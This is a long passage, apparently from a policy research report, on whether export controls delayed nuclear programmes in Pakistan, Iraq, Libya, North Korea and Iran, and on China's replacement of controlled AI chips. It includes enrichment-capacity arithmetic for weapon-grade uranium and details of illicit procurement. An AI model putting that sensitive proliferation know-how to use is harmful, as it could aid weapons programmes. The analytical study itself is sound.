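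The main weakness of this case is that nobody can observe what would have happened without controls. Blackford made a related point, that successes are often decisions by mid-level officials, while failures make headlines. Some countries may also have never started because parts were hard to get, and they would not appear in Kemp's histories, which cover only countries that tried. However, controls can't be credited with all of this restraint, because many countries stopped short of weapons for reasons unrelated to parts. Kemp mentions their economic and security ties with the United States, and Montgomery thinks a lack of motive kept Sweden and Japan, among others, from going beyond exploration.

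### Bad management

Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, puts more weight on how governments run their programmes. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that building a weapon depends on scientists and engineers who can work as professionals. Rulers who treat the state as their personal property tend to prevent this by interfering in technical decisions and rewarding loyalty over competence. Nuclear weapons programmes that began after about 1970 took longer and failed more often than earlier ones, and Hymans attributes this mainly to the kind of state that started them.

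Other research supports this. Montgomery, citing several studies, writes that personalistic regimes, apart from military ones, seem to seek nuclear weapons more often but succeed less often. Kemp partly agrees. He told MIT News that the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme, and that political, bureaucratic or cultural institutions seem to have held back Libya and possibly Iraq.

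Japan's experience suggests that a country can lose time even with a strong industrial base. Its centrifuge programme had persistent problems, and in 2017 Kemp attributed some of them to a research culture in which junior staff could not openly disagree with their superiors. This explanation deserves some caution, because it is easy to attribute problems to national culture after the fact. But a shortage of engineering skill or industrial goods is an even less likely cause.

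Hymans's argument is difficult to test for two reasons. Supplier controls tightened in the same decades that programmes slowed, so either controls or bad management could explain the slowdown. A programme may also be called badly managed simply because it failed. Pakistan's produced enough enriched uranium for a weapon within about a decade, despite little oversight of Khan and a damaging rivalry between its uranium and plutonium efforts. If it had produced nothing, it would now be a standard example of bad management. A fair test would have to judge management from records made before anyone knew the result.

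### Foreign help that slows a programme

Montgomery argues that foreign help can itself slow a programme. Drawings and parts do not come with tacit knowledge, the practical understanding engineers gain by doing the work and cannot easily write down. The recipient does not know why the designer chose one material over another, so it cannot tell which changes are safe. The design may also assume industries that the recipient lacks. A state that had already begun work on something simpler may have to abandon that work.

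Montgomery argues that such transfers slow proliferation, using Khan's network as evidence even though it seems to be a clear case of the opposite. Khan stole incomplete and partly wrong plans for a centrifuge that Urenco had already abandoned. Pakistan had intended to develop a simpler centrifuge with a single short tube. It switched to Khan's longer machine, whose joined tubes and bellows were harder to make, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans as well. Kemp estimates that the design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for countries that developed a simple machine alone. Khan then passed the same difficult design to Iran and Libya.

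One comparison is not enough to conclude that Khan's theft delayed Pakistan by four years, as these figures suggest. Pakistan enriched its first uranium in 1978, less than three years after Khan came home, so the six years must run to a later stage of development. The six years also overlap with the supplier campaign that began in November 1978, which may account for some of the difference. Montgomery himself observes that the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it. If so, they would have been slower than average even without help.

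His argument is more convincing about how the help affected a state's choices. Stolen plans made the harder machine look like a short cut, and once Pakistan had chosen it, it needed bellows and other parts from abroad. This made Pakistan more vulnerable to supplier controls than it would have been with the simpler design. Part of any delay the controls caused was therefore a result of the help Pakistan had received.

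### Iraq

Iraq began its centrifuge programme in 1987 with an old American design. By early 1988, according to *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, it was having trouble making components and running its test machines. It had also imported equipment for making rotors but could not make usable ones with it. Iraq had bought half of H+H Metalform, which then put it in touch with two German experts, Walter Busse and Bruno Stemmler, who had worked on Urenco-type centrifuges for the German firm MAN.

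In August 1988 Stemmler flew to Baghdad with a bag of classified design documents. Iraqi officials later said the visit "provided a clear road" to a much better machine. He also fairly easily repaired a vacuum system fault that had been holding up Iraq's tests. The study concludes that if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait in August 1990, by the mid-1990s it would probably have had plants that could make enough uranium for several weapons a year.

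This counts against the view that foreign help generally slows programmes. But Iraq received people as well as drawings. Stemmler and Busse could answer questions and look at what had gone wrong, which is how tacit knowledge passes from one engineer to another. By Montgomery's reasoning, this kind of help should work better than old parts from Khan. Even so, the Iraqis found that some of Busse's knowledge was out of date.

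Iraq's experience fits Kemp's view that organising research is the hard part, because Iraq had bought equipment it could not use. It fits his claim about basic machines less well. Kemp's research indicates that the head of Iraq's programme had a copy of Zippe's openly published work, yet Iraq started with an inferior design and made little progress until the Germans came. However, a capable team might not have needed their help.

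Supplier controls had a mixed effect. They failed to keep classified designs in Germany, which probably saved Iraq years. H+H agreed to supply about 50 steel rotors but could not make them well enough, which delayed Iraq even though no government had refused the rotors. Controls may still have contributed indirectly to this delay, since without them Iraq could have gone to an experienced rotor manufacturer.

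Iraq made this progress while Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, was in charge of the programme. That is awkward for Hymans, because the appointment was so personal. Kamel's power may have helped by giving the engineers money and priority, or the damage might have appeared later, when Iraq tried to move from test machines to a plant. The projection for the mid-1990s assumes that Iraq would have managed that step, which neither Pakistan nor Iran found easy.

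### Libya

Libya had money and willing suppliers, but its general level of technical development was low. NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview* explains that Libya therefore concentrated on foreign suppliers, and that in 1970 it reportedly even tried to buy finished nuclear weapons from China. Libya later took the same approach on a smaller scale when it ordered 10,000 centrifuges from Khan's network. Khan said the Libyans and Iranians "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how".

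Almost every explanation for delay fits Libya. The network had not found anyone to make the steel rotors, as one would expect if controls were working. Libya's engineers would probably have struggled to run the machines even with rotors. The design was difficult, and Libya had chosen it because someone offered to sell it. Montgomery adds that Libya may have wanted the programme partly as a bargaining chip, which would have given it less reason to hurry.

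Libya's failure to build a simple centrifuge of its own is more informative. According to Kemp, the necessary information was public, the tools were ordinary, and Libya had decades to try. Its weakness at home therefore explains why it depended on suppliers, but that dependence also made supplier controls effective. If an established company had been allowed to sell Libya a complete plant and operate it, poor engineering at home would have mattered much less. Kemp himself accepts that technology barriers can make a government's internal limitations worse.

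### North Korea

North Korea is the hardest case to reconcile with the view that controls keep states to inferior centrifuges. Although poor and isolated, it chose Pakistan's steel-rotor P-2 over the easier P-1. Montgomery judged that it was probably making the parts at home by 2009. In 2013 Kemp and the security consultant Joshua Pollack presented evidence from public sources that North Korea could build centrifuges and other enrichment equipment itself. MIT News reported that the country "may have managed an end-run" around the restrictions.

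Public sources can show that a country's engineers know how to make a part, but not how many good ones its factories produce or where the raw materials come from. North Korea might have been making its rotors from imported steel, as Pakistan did for years. Earlier in the programme, it tried to buy aluminium tubes abroad, and their dimensions showed that they were meant for centrifuges. Controls could therefore have delayed the programme before North Korea learned to make its own parts, but nobody outside the country knows for how long.

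North Korea is also a problem for Hymans's argument, because few states are ruled more personally. A ruler's determination, or a well-protected weapons industry, may make up for bad institutions elsewhere. North Korea also started from a Pakistani design and seems to have benefited from it. Montgomery replies that its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not make that test happen sooner. He accepts that the centrifuges have added to the size of the arsenal, which suggests that foreign help sped up the enrichment part of the programme.

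If Pollack and Kemp are right, supplier controls can lose most of their effect even against a poor country that is determined and can organise the work. Albright's side could answer that few governments would put up with what North Korea has endured to build its enrichment programme.

### What would separate the explanations

Studying more countries would not help much to show whether controls or weaknesses at home caused the delay, since there are only about twenty programmes and they differ in too many ways. Records from inside a single programme would be more useful. The table shows what those records might contain if one of the two causes were mainly responsible.

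| Evidence | Missing parts | Weakness at home | A bad foreign design |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is in the storeroom | Machines lacking one or two restricted components | Complete machines that nobody can run | Complete machines that keep failing in the same way |
| What ends a hold-up | A delivery | A new adviser, manager or budget | A change of design |
| Which work is late | Only work that needs restricted goods | Most work, including ordinary construction | Work on the borrowed machine, but not on simpler ones |

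By these tests, the thousands of idle centrifuges reported at Kahuta in 1986 are evidence against missing parts as the cause of Pakistan's delay, although they do not show whether its engineers or its borrowed design was at fault. Iraq's vacuum fault suggests weakness at home, because a visit from one adviser was enough to fix it. The missing rotors in Libya's order are the best evidence that controls caused delay. Iran's change from steel to carbon-fibre rotors is harder to classify, since a new design ended the delay, but Iran adopted it because it could not get the steel part.

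In many cases the effects of controls and of weaknesses at home cannot be separated, even in principle. Suppose suppliers refuse the same part to two states that each have a two-year supply. One has good engineers and replaces the part in one year, while the other needs five. The refusal delays only the second state, by three years. The control and the state's own weakness together cause this delay, since removing either would prevent all of it. American officials understood this in 1981, when they described the campaign against Pakistan as a way of exploiting its shortage of engineers.

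Kemp and Albright therefore disagree less than they seem to. Both can accept that controls delay weak programmes more than strong ones, but they differ over how many future proliferators will be weak. Kemp expects only a few to be, because ordinary industrial skills have spread so widely. But Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and Libya all sought foreign help long after the basic machine became public knowledge, which suggests that governments that want weapons are less capable, or less patient, than the average country in his histories.

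An analyst would need the dates and stocks used in the delay formula, and the number of people working on each substitute, to quantify the effect. The technical directors whom Kemp interviewed must know some of this, but even staff numbers and budgets remain unpublished for most programmes.

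## How estimates of delay were made and how they turned out

Without those records, most published figures are forecasts of when a state would have enough HEU for a weapon. A forecast supplies only one of the two dates needed to estimate delay. The other is when the state would have reached the same point without controls, which nobody can observe. A forecast can substitute for that date only if it was accurate and left out the effect of the controls.

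### Engineers' estimates by class of country

The earliest estimates come from the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, the contractor whose small team built a working cascade for the US Atomic Energy Commission. In February 1960 its analysts sorted countries into three classes by industry and education, and estimated how long each class would need to produce HEU with centrifuges. They revised the figures in 1964. The table draws on the 1960 report and a summary of the 1964 one, both published by the National Security Archive.

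| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without knowledge of American work | 1964, with that knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | Sweden, West Germany | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Brazil, Israel | 6.5 years | about 9 years | about 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Egypt, Pakistan (named in 1964) | 8 years, with an industrial country's help | not possible | about 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

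The estimates grew longer even though Union Carbide's team had needed only 15 months for its cascade. Perhaps the company had learned how much work it took to get from a cascade to a plant. In 1960 its analysts had seen no sign that anyone had run even two centrifuges connected together, so they had little evidence for how much time to allow for that step.

The 1964 figures are unusual because they estimate the time a country would need both with and without knowledge of American work. Without it, an industrial country would need three more years and an intermediate one two more. The difference is in effect an estimate of the delay that American secrecy would cause. If the analysts underestimated how long a country takes to build a factory, both figures in a pair would be too short by a similar amount, so the difference would change little.

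Pakistan is a rough test of the last row. It decided to build a centrifuge plant in November 1974 and had stolen designs and imported equipment, so the 1964 estimate gives late 1983. According to Khan, Pakistan had enough HEU for a weapon in 1984, while ACDA's director wrote in June 1986 that it had enough for at least one device. The estimate was therefore between a few months and two and a half years too early.

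The forecast was good for one made twenty years ahead. It assumed that Pakistan could import what it needed, so it is closer than most to a forecast of what would have happened without controls. But Union Carbide changed its figure for industrial countries by three years between 1960 and 1964, so a two-year gap could easily be an error in the forecast.

The same method gives far too early a date for Iran. Adding even the longest estimate, nine years, to a 1985 start gives 1994, when Iran had not yet successfully tested a single machine. Engineers' estimates tend to be too short for programmes like Iran's because they assume steady work under competent management. They may be too long for capable countries, given Kemp's evidence that many of them developed a simple centrifuge quickly by themselves. However, his dates are not directly comparable with Union Carbide's, because his are for a working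 machine and Union Carbide's are for a plant.

### American forecasts for Pakistan

Intelligence agencies forecast for one country at a time and revise as they learn more. The forecasts below come from documents published by the National Security Archive and the Wilson Center, except the last, which appeared earlier in the account of Pakistan's programme. The final column compares each forecast with the two dates for when Pakistan first had enough HEU for a weapon, 1984 and June 1986.

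| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1974 | US intelligence | No weapon before 1980, and only with extensive foreign help | Correct |
| December 1975 | US intelligence | A plutonium device as early as 1978, given a reprocessing plant | Pakistan did not get the plant |
| April 1978 | CIA | Long odds against a bomb, "perhaps for the next decade or longer" | Two to four years too late, if read as 1988 |
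| November 1978 | An Indian diplomat | A nuclear capability in two or three years | At least two years too early |
| January 1979 | US intelligence | Enough HEU for a test by 1983, but more likely 1984 | Between correct and about two years too early |
| August 1984 | CIA | No significant quantity for at least two years | About right by the later date, too late by Khan's |

The estimates erred in both directions. In nine months of 1978 and early 1979, American intelligence shortened its estimate for Pakistan from a decade or more to about five years. It did so because analysts had learned of the centrifuges, which the April 1978 study did not consider, and not because Pakistan had suddenly sped up. A change in a forecast can therefore reflect what forecasters have learned rather than a change in the programme's pace.

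The January 1979 forecast was also more accurate about HEU than about plutonium. Its date for a Pakistani plutonium device was 1982 at the latest, but the unfinished French plant stayed an empty shell for decades. Around the same time, the State Department corrected a rumour in New Delhi that Pakistan would have a bomb in two or three months. It privately told its embassy that three to five years was more likely.

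The December 1975 study gave the "earliest technical feasible date" for eight countries to have a device, not the date when it expected them to have one. It listed Taiwan and Argentina for 1978, South Korea for 1979, Brazil and Yugoslavia for 1980, and Iran, then under the Shah, for 1982. None of these six ever built a weapon, but because the dates were not predictions, this does not show that the study overestimated the six countries' progress or that controls succeeded.

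It can be as hard to establish when a state had enough uranium for a weapon as it was to forecast it. India's intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing, judged that Pakistan had enough weapon-grade uranium for one or two weapons by 1981–82, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, which notes that other observers consider this much too early. That date probably was much too early for uranium that Pakistan had enriched itself. But if China gave Pakistan 50 kg of HEU in 1982, the agency's estimate of the total was about right, whether or not the agency knew of the gift.

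American officials also had a reason to put off recognising a Pakistani bomb, because doing so would have ended aid. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that a State Department memo of June 1983 described "unambiguous evidence" of a weapons programme, while aid continued. An analyst who took 1990, when the United States ended aid, as the year Pakistan succeeded would think the January 1979 forecast was six years too early, and might attribute to controls a gap that American aid policy had created.

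### Calculating from a plant's capacity

Once a plant is running, an analyst can estimate how long it would need to make a weapon's worth of uranium. The estimate depends on the number of machines, the output of each and the separative work required.

JTA's *Iran halted work on a nuclear weapons program*, a news agency report of December 2007, said inspectors had found Iran operating 3,000 centrifuges the month before. At 0.8 SWU a year each, they would have produced 2,400 SWU a year. If Iran had wanted 20 kg of 90% uranium, roughly enough for one simple weapon, and had left 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, each kilogram would have taken about 193 SWU and 218 kg of natural uranium. The full 20 kg would have taken about 3,860 SWU, or 19 months of the plant's output.

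The next table shows how much that answer depends on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | SWU a year | SWU needed | Months to 20 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 3,860 | 19 |
| Waste contains 0.5% uranium-235 | 2,400 | 3,080 | 15 |
| Each machine produces 2 SWU a year | 6,000 | 3,860 | 8 |
| Each machine produces 3 SWU a year | 9,000 | 3,860 | 5 |
| Only half the machines work | 1,200 | 3,860 | 39 |
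| Plant starts with 3.5% uranium | 2,400 | 1,080 | 5 |

Leaving more uranium-235 in the waste saves four months but nearly doubles the natural uranium required. The figures used earlier for Pakistan, about 150 SWU per kilogram, imply waste with roughly this much uranium-235. The rows for 2 and 3 SWU use Iran's early claims for the IR-1. An analyst who believed those claims would have expected enough uranium for a weapon in less than half the time that the machines' later performance implies.

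The last row assumes a stock of about 640 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5%. The same plant would have needed 14 months to make that stock, so Iran could have appeared to be producing only reactor fuel for most of the 19 months.

Capacity calculations can also convert a shortage of machines into a length of delay. If a lack of parts had left Natanz with 2,500 machines instead of 3,000, the plant would have needed 23 months instead of 19, a delay of four months. This is probably the clearest way to estimate how much a control slows a plant's growth, if the analyst knows that the missing machines would have worked. For Kahuta in 1986, a calculation that included the idle centrifuges would have overstated output about sevenfold. Estimates tend to give dates that are too early, because analysts can count machines more easily than they can find out how well they run.

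### The 2007 forecast for Iran

In a joint 2007 estimate, quoted in World Politics Review's *NIE on Iran’s Nuclear Weapons*, the US intelligence agencies judged with moderate confidence that Iran would probably be able to produce enough HEU for a weapon "sometime during the 2010-2015 time frame". They thought late 2009 was the earliest possible date but very unlikely, because Iran still had significant technical problems running its centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Iran was unlikely to have this capability before 2013. The estimate also allowed for a date after 2015 (KPBS, 2007).

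The agencies had made a similar forecast in 2005, when they called an Iranian weapon unlikely before the "early-to-mid next decade", according to the Washington Institute's *How Much Does Weaponization Matter*. The State Department's bureau also kept its date. According to Global Issues' *IRAN* (2009), the director of national intelligence gave the Senate the same 2013 judgement in February 2009, while the media were reporting much earlier dates.

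The forecast is hard to check because Iran is not known to have made a weapon's worth of 90% uranium. But the agencies were forecasting when Iran would be able to make it, and installed capacity gives a rough date for that. Making 20 kg in a year takes about 4,800 IR-1 centrifuges. At its average rate of installation, Iran would have had that many by late 2008 and could have finished its first 20 kg around the end of 2009 if everything worked. By November 2013 it had more than 18,000, and even if only half were running, they could have made 20 kg from natural uranium in six or seven months.

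The 2010–2015 range therefore looks correct, and Iran probably had the capacity early in that period. By this measure the State Department's date was too late. Its analysts might answer that rearranging the cascades for HEU would have caused problems that a capacity calculation does not include. Iran never rearranged them for this purpose, so that objection was not tested.

The forecast was also unlikely to prove wrong, because its main range covered six calendar years and, with the exceptions on either side, it excluded very little after 2009. The range may have fairly reflected what the agencies knew, but it was too wide to detect a delay of two or three years. The agencies also made the estimate a year after the UN had banned supplies to Iran's enrichment programme, so they presumably took the ban into account. Even a perfect forecast of this kind would not show when Iran would have succeeded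 without the ban.

### The two-year claim for Pakistan

The best-known official figure for delay itself is ACDA's, which concerns the campaign of demarches to supplier governments. In a secret memo of 14 August 1981, *Report on Diplomatic Actions Taken Concerning Foreign, Nuclear-Related Supplies to Pakistan*, Williamson (1981) wrote that in enrichment the cumulative effect of Pakistan's difficulties had been "a delay of approximately two years".

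The memo mentions setbacks to the Pakistani programme's "schedule" but does not say whether this baseline was Pakistan's own plan, an American forecast or ACDA's idea of how fast the work should have gone. It also does not explain how the agency derived its two-year figure from particular refusals. A programme's own plan would be a poor baseline, because such plans are usually optimistic and every ordinary slippage would be attributed to the campaign.

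If the baseline was the American forecast of January 1979, which favoured 1984, a two-year delay gives 1986, the year ACDA's director wrote that Pakistan had enough HEU for a device. But Pakistan could have reached that point before he wrote. If Khan's date of 1984 is right, the forecast was correct and there was no delay relative to it.

Two years is also a large delay to claim for a campaign that had run for only 33 months when Williamson wrote. If it had already delayed Pakistan by 24 months, Pakistan had done only nine months' worth of planned work since November 1978, a period in which it apparently ran its first cascade and enriched uranium to a few percent. More likely, he was including time that he expected Pakistan to lose later. Switzerland, for example, had only recently seized about 500 rotors, the first shipment of an order for about 6,500. Part of the two years would then also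 be a forecast, which depends on how quickly Pakistan could find or make other rotors.

Several details make the memo more credible. Williamson thought the delay to plutonium reprocessing was probably smaller and harder to assess, and he conceded that controls had not seriously impeded Pakistan's uranium hexafluoride plant. He also reported that France had stopped 9,000 of the 10,000 bellows Pakistan ordered from one company, a serious loss for a programme that was just beginning to build in quantity.

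Those parts might not have produced two more years of progress, since they might only have added to the machines that later stood idle at Kahuta. But rotors and bellows from specialised European companies might also have worked better than the ones Pakistan used, in which case the refusals were part of the reason the machines stood idle.

These estimates probably overstate the delay. The intelligence committee had asked the State Department's intelligence bureau to write the report, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency took over the job because it had initiated nearly all the demarches. The report was meant for a study of Pakistan's nuclear programme, so an official's claim could become part of an intelligence assessment, and someone might later cite that assessment as independent support for the claim.

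ACDA could also have missed some of the delay, since it would not have known of companies that quietly turned Pakistan away. Two years is a plausible upper estimate of the campaign's effect up to 1981, but the memo lacks the evidence to confirm it.

### Comparing programmes

Delay can be estimated without forecasts by comparing statistically how long programmes took when they faced controls with how long they took when they did not. In a small example, Montgomery compared six years for Khan's centrifuge design with an average of two for a simple machine, although he did so to argue that foreign help had slowed Pakistan.

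There are too few programmes for this to work well. Suppose that ten had run without controls and ten with them, and that times within each group had a standard deviation of three years. These numbers are invented, but twenty is about the number of programmes in Kemp's histories. The standard error of the difference between the two averages would be

3 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 1.3 years,

and a 95% confidence interval would extend about 2.8 years on either side of the measured difference. If controls really caused a delay of two years, the comparison would usually fail to distinguish it from zero.

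Data on more programmes would narrow the interval around the estimated delay but would not remove two opposing biases, and nobody knows which is larger. Late starters with weak institutions tended to face the strictest controls, which makes controls look more effective than they were. The data also leave out states that never started, which makes controls look less effective.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

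Researchers have had more success studying the forecasts. *Misunderestimation* (2006), an early version of a study that Montgomery and Adam Mount published in 2014, examined American intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or got them right, mainly for reasons connected with policy. *Weapons grade* (2010), by the journalist Geoff Koch, put the number of overestimated programmes at nine of the 16, including those of Iran, Libya and North Korea.

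Montgomery's explanation is that estimates "seem to track policy closely". Koch relates that American warnings about North Korea grew more ominous as relations worsened in the early 2000s, and that analysts declared that the country had a centrifuge programme. In mid-2010 Montgomery doubted this assessment, but by that December, as the National Security Archive noted, North Korea had disclosed a centrifuge plant. The disclosure made the assessment look much less like an overestimate, though the analysts may still have exaggerated how far the work had got in 2002.

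Other studies judge the agencies' estimates more favourably. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) collected almost 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966 and found that close to 80% of those that could be tested were correct. Accuracy rose from poor in the late 1950s to high in the 1960s. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, and concluded that the agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race.

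Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. The two more favourable studies are mainly about whether analysts could tell if a government wanted nuclear weapons, while Montgomery and Mount examined how far programmes had progressed. An agency can judge intentions well and progress badly. Progress matters more for estimates of delay, and the record suggests that American forecasts of it have more often been too early than too late.

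Scoring even a single forecast involves some judgement. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* recounts that British intelligence predicted in 1969 that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India exploded a device five years and four months later. The prediction was literally correct, but a minister who had relied on it would have been badly surprised. In 1965 the same analysts had written that India could test a device within 12 to 18 months of deciding to. Outsiders may not know when such a decision is made, so a forecast of this kind can be accurate and still give no usable date.

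### Why an early forecast does not prove that controls worked

Suppose that analysts expect a state to have enough HEU in year F and it gets there in year A. If N is the year in which it would have got there without controls, then

A − F = (A − N) + (N − F).

The first term on the right is the delay the controls caused, and the second is the forecast's error as a prediction of a world without controls. Only the left-hand side is observable. For Pakistan, which was forecast to succeed in 1984 and did so in 1986, it is two years. If the forecast was exactly right for a world without controls, N is 1984 and the controls delayed Pakistan by two years. If the forecast was two years too early, as American forecasts often were, N is 1986 and the controls caused no delay.

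The first Soviet bomb shows why the gap between forecast and outcome is a poor measure of the effect of controls. At the end of the Second World War, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, American intelligence considered 1953 the most probable date, and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 20 years. The Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949. By that measure, American secrecy brought the Soviet bomb forward by four years, which is implausible. The same reasoning is no more reliable when a programme finishes later than forecast.

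When a forecast already allows for controls, the gap leaves out some or all of the delay they caused. By January 1979 the campaign against Pakistan's purchases had begun, and the CIA expected export controls to have only a marginal effect. If its forecast included that small effect, F already contained part of the delay. If a forecast fully allowed for controls and proved exactly right, the gap would be zero even if controls had delayed the state by ten years, so an accurate forecast is not evidence that controls failed.

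An alarming forecast can also prompt governments to cut aid, sabotage the programme or negotiate, as well as tighten controls, and any of these may delay the programme. Iran stopped expanding its programme in November 2013 because of an agreement, so a forecast for 2014 that extended its earlier growth would have been too high even if no parts had run short.

A better baseline would be a pair of forecasts made before the controls began, one assuming free supply and the other assuming refusal. Union Carbide's 1964 study came close to this for American secrets, but it did not separately estimate the effect of refusing equipment. The August 1974 forecast for Pakistan was that any weapon would depend on extensive foreign assistance, which Khan's theft and the purchases in Europe then supplied. The forecast did not include a later date for a Pakistan without such help, which would have been needed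 to estimate the controls' effect.

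## How far China has replaced controlled chips and chipmaking tools

Supplier states now use the same method on AI hardware. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them, and the Netherlands has restricted the most important of these machines. By late 2026 Chinese companies were designing and making their own AI chips, but they still printed the circuits with imported machines. China had built a few of the simpler circuit-printing machines itself, but had not yet made a working chip with the most advanced kind.

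### From lithography machine to AI chip

Developers train and run AI models on accelerators, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs the leading ones, and AMD is a smaller rival. Both companies are American and outsource manufacturing, chiefly to TSMC of Taiwan. In China, Huawei designs the best-known accelerator, the Ascend, and SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, makes it.

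A chip factory, or fab, builds up circuits in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to transfer a pattern onto the wafer. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means smaller circuits. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) says that TSMC began making 7 nm chips in 2018 and now makes 2 nm ones, while China's most advanced domestically made chips are still 7 nm.

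Fabs print their finest patterns with two kinds of machine. Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus light with a wavelength of 193 nm through a layer of water. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nm, which lets them print much finer detail. They produce this light by firing lasers at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, and they focus it with mirrors because ordinary lenses would absorb it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes commercial EUV machines, which cost about $250 million each and contain more than 100,000 components. ASML also has nearly 99% of the market for immersion DUV machines.

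Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Without enough HBM, even a fast processor is idle much of the time.

China could therefore replace Nvidia's accelerators and still depend on foreign memory, machines or materials, much as Iran made centrifuge rotors from imported carbon fibre.

### The controls and the permitted sales

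The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines out of China, and in September 2020 Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories. ASML, the Dutch company that makes EUV machines, told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer in China (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025).

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced much broader controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands extended its restrictions to the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines in 2023. That October BIS also barred exports of controlled chips to third countries if the chips were for a company headquartered in China. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, but the Trump administration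 announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump then reopened part of the trade, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older accelerator, to approved Chinese customers. In January 2026 BIS began reviewing such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists three conditions: shipments to China cannot exceed half of what the exporter ships to American customers for domestic use, a third party must test the chips in the United States, and the chips incur a 25% tariff on the way to China.

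Licensing records that a congressional committee released in November 2026 show that BIS had approved nearly 880,000 accelerators from Nvidia and AMD, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The companies had asked for far more. The internet company Alibaba, for example, sought about 950,000 and received permission for 75,000.

Few of these chips reached mainland China. In July a senior American official told Congress that exports of the H200 had so far been "minimal". By then China was also restricting them to push its companies towards domestic chips. In August it let the first ones in under its own case-by-case licences. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting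 in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason.

China's shortage of Nvidia chips is now partly its own choice, so it is no longer a reliable measure of what American controls achieve.

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries' data centres. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. According to The National Law Review's *BIS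 Buys a New Toaster* (2026), BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered rented computing, which surprised many in the industry. Data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, so the effect was not yet visible at the end of the year.

In December 2026, Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would bar China from buying most of the DUV machines it can still import and give allied governments eight months to adopt the same restrictions.

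### Huawei's accelerators

China has gone further in replacing Nvidia's chips for running models than for training them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. But DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still trained their models mainly on Nvidia chips in September 2026, Inc. Russia reported.

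A single Huawei Ascend chip is much weaker than Nvidia's best. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) puts the Ascend 910C at an estimated 60% to 70% of the H100's speed in running large language models, and at about one-seventh of the low-precision computing power of Nvidia's much newer B300. Neither figure is a careful independent measurement, and the 910C is no longer Huawei's newest chip. But Huawei does trail on single-chip performance, as Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, concedes.

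Xu also said that Huawei estimates its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report, notes that the claim came without sales figures and that nobody has independently verified it. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of which chips customers would choose if both were freely available, because both governments keep most Nvidia chips out of China.

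Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting many of them. It says it has deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes", groups of tightly linked 910C chips that work as one machine, and will soon be able to connect up to 100,000 Ascend chips in a cluster. This approach works better when chips are plentiful, and Huawei doesn't have enough. Xu said the company has no plans for large exports because it cannot meet demand at home. Huawei has also raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, blaming a component shortage.

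At its annual conference in September 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027. It plans successors for 2028 and 2029, each with about twice the computing power of the one before. If it keeps to this schedule, the 2029 chip would be about eight times as powerful as the 950 series. However, Huawei admitted that supply could not keep up, as Peddie (2026) noted in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, so the earlier launch does not mean that more chips will be available.

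Huawei's phones are a rare case in which the time needed to replace controlled chips can be measured. Restrictions disrupted Huawei's supply of advanced phone chips after 2020, and phones with its own Kirin processors returned to the market in August 2023, according to Global Times' *Huawei’s Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (2026). That was almost three years after Huawei lost access to the chipmaker TSMC. Huawei says it has since shipped more than 100 million devices with these chips. Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the dates are easy to check, and they show a delay followed by a recovery.

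### Advanced production without EUV

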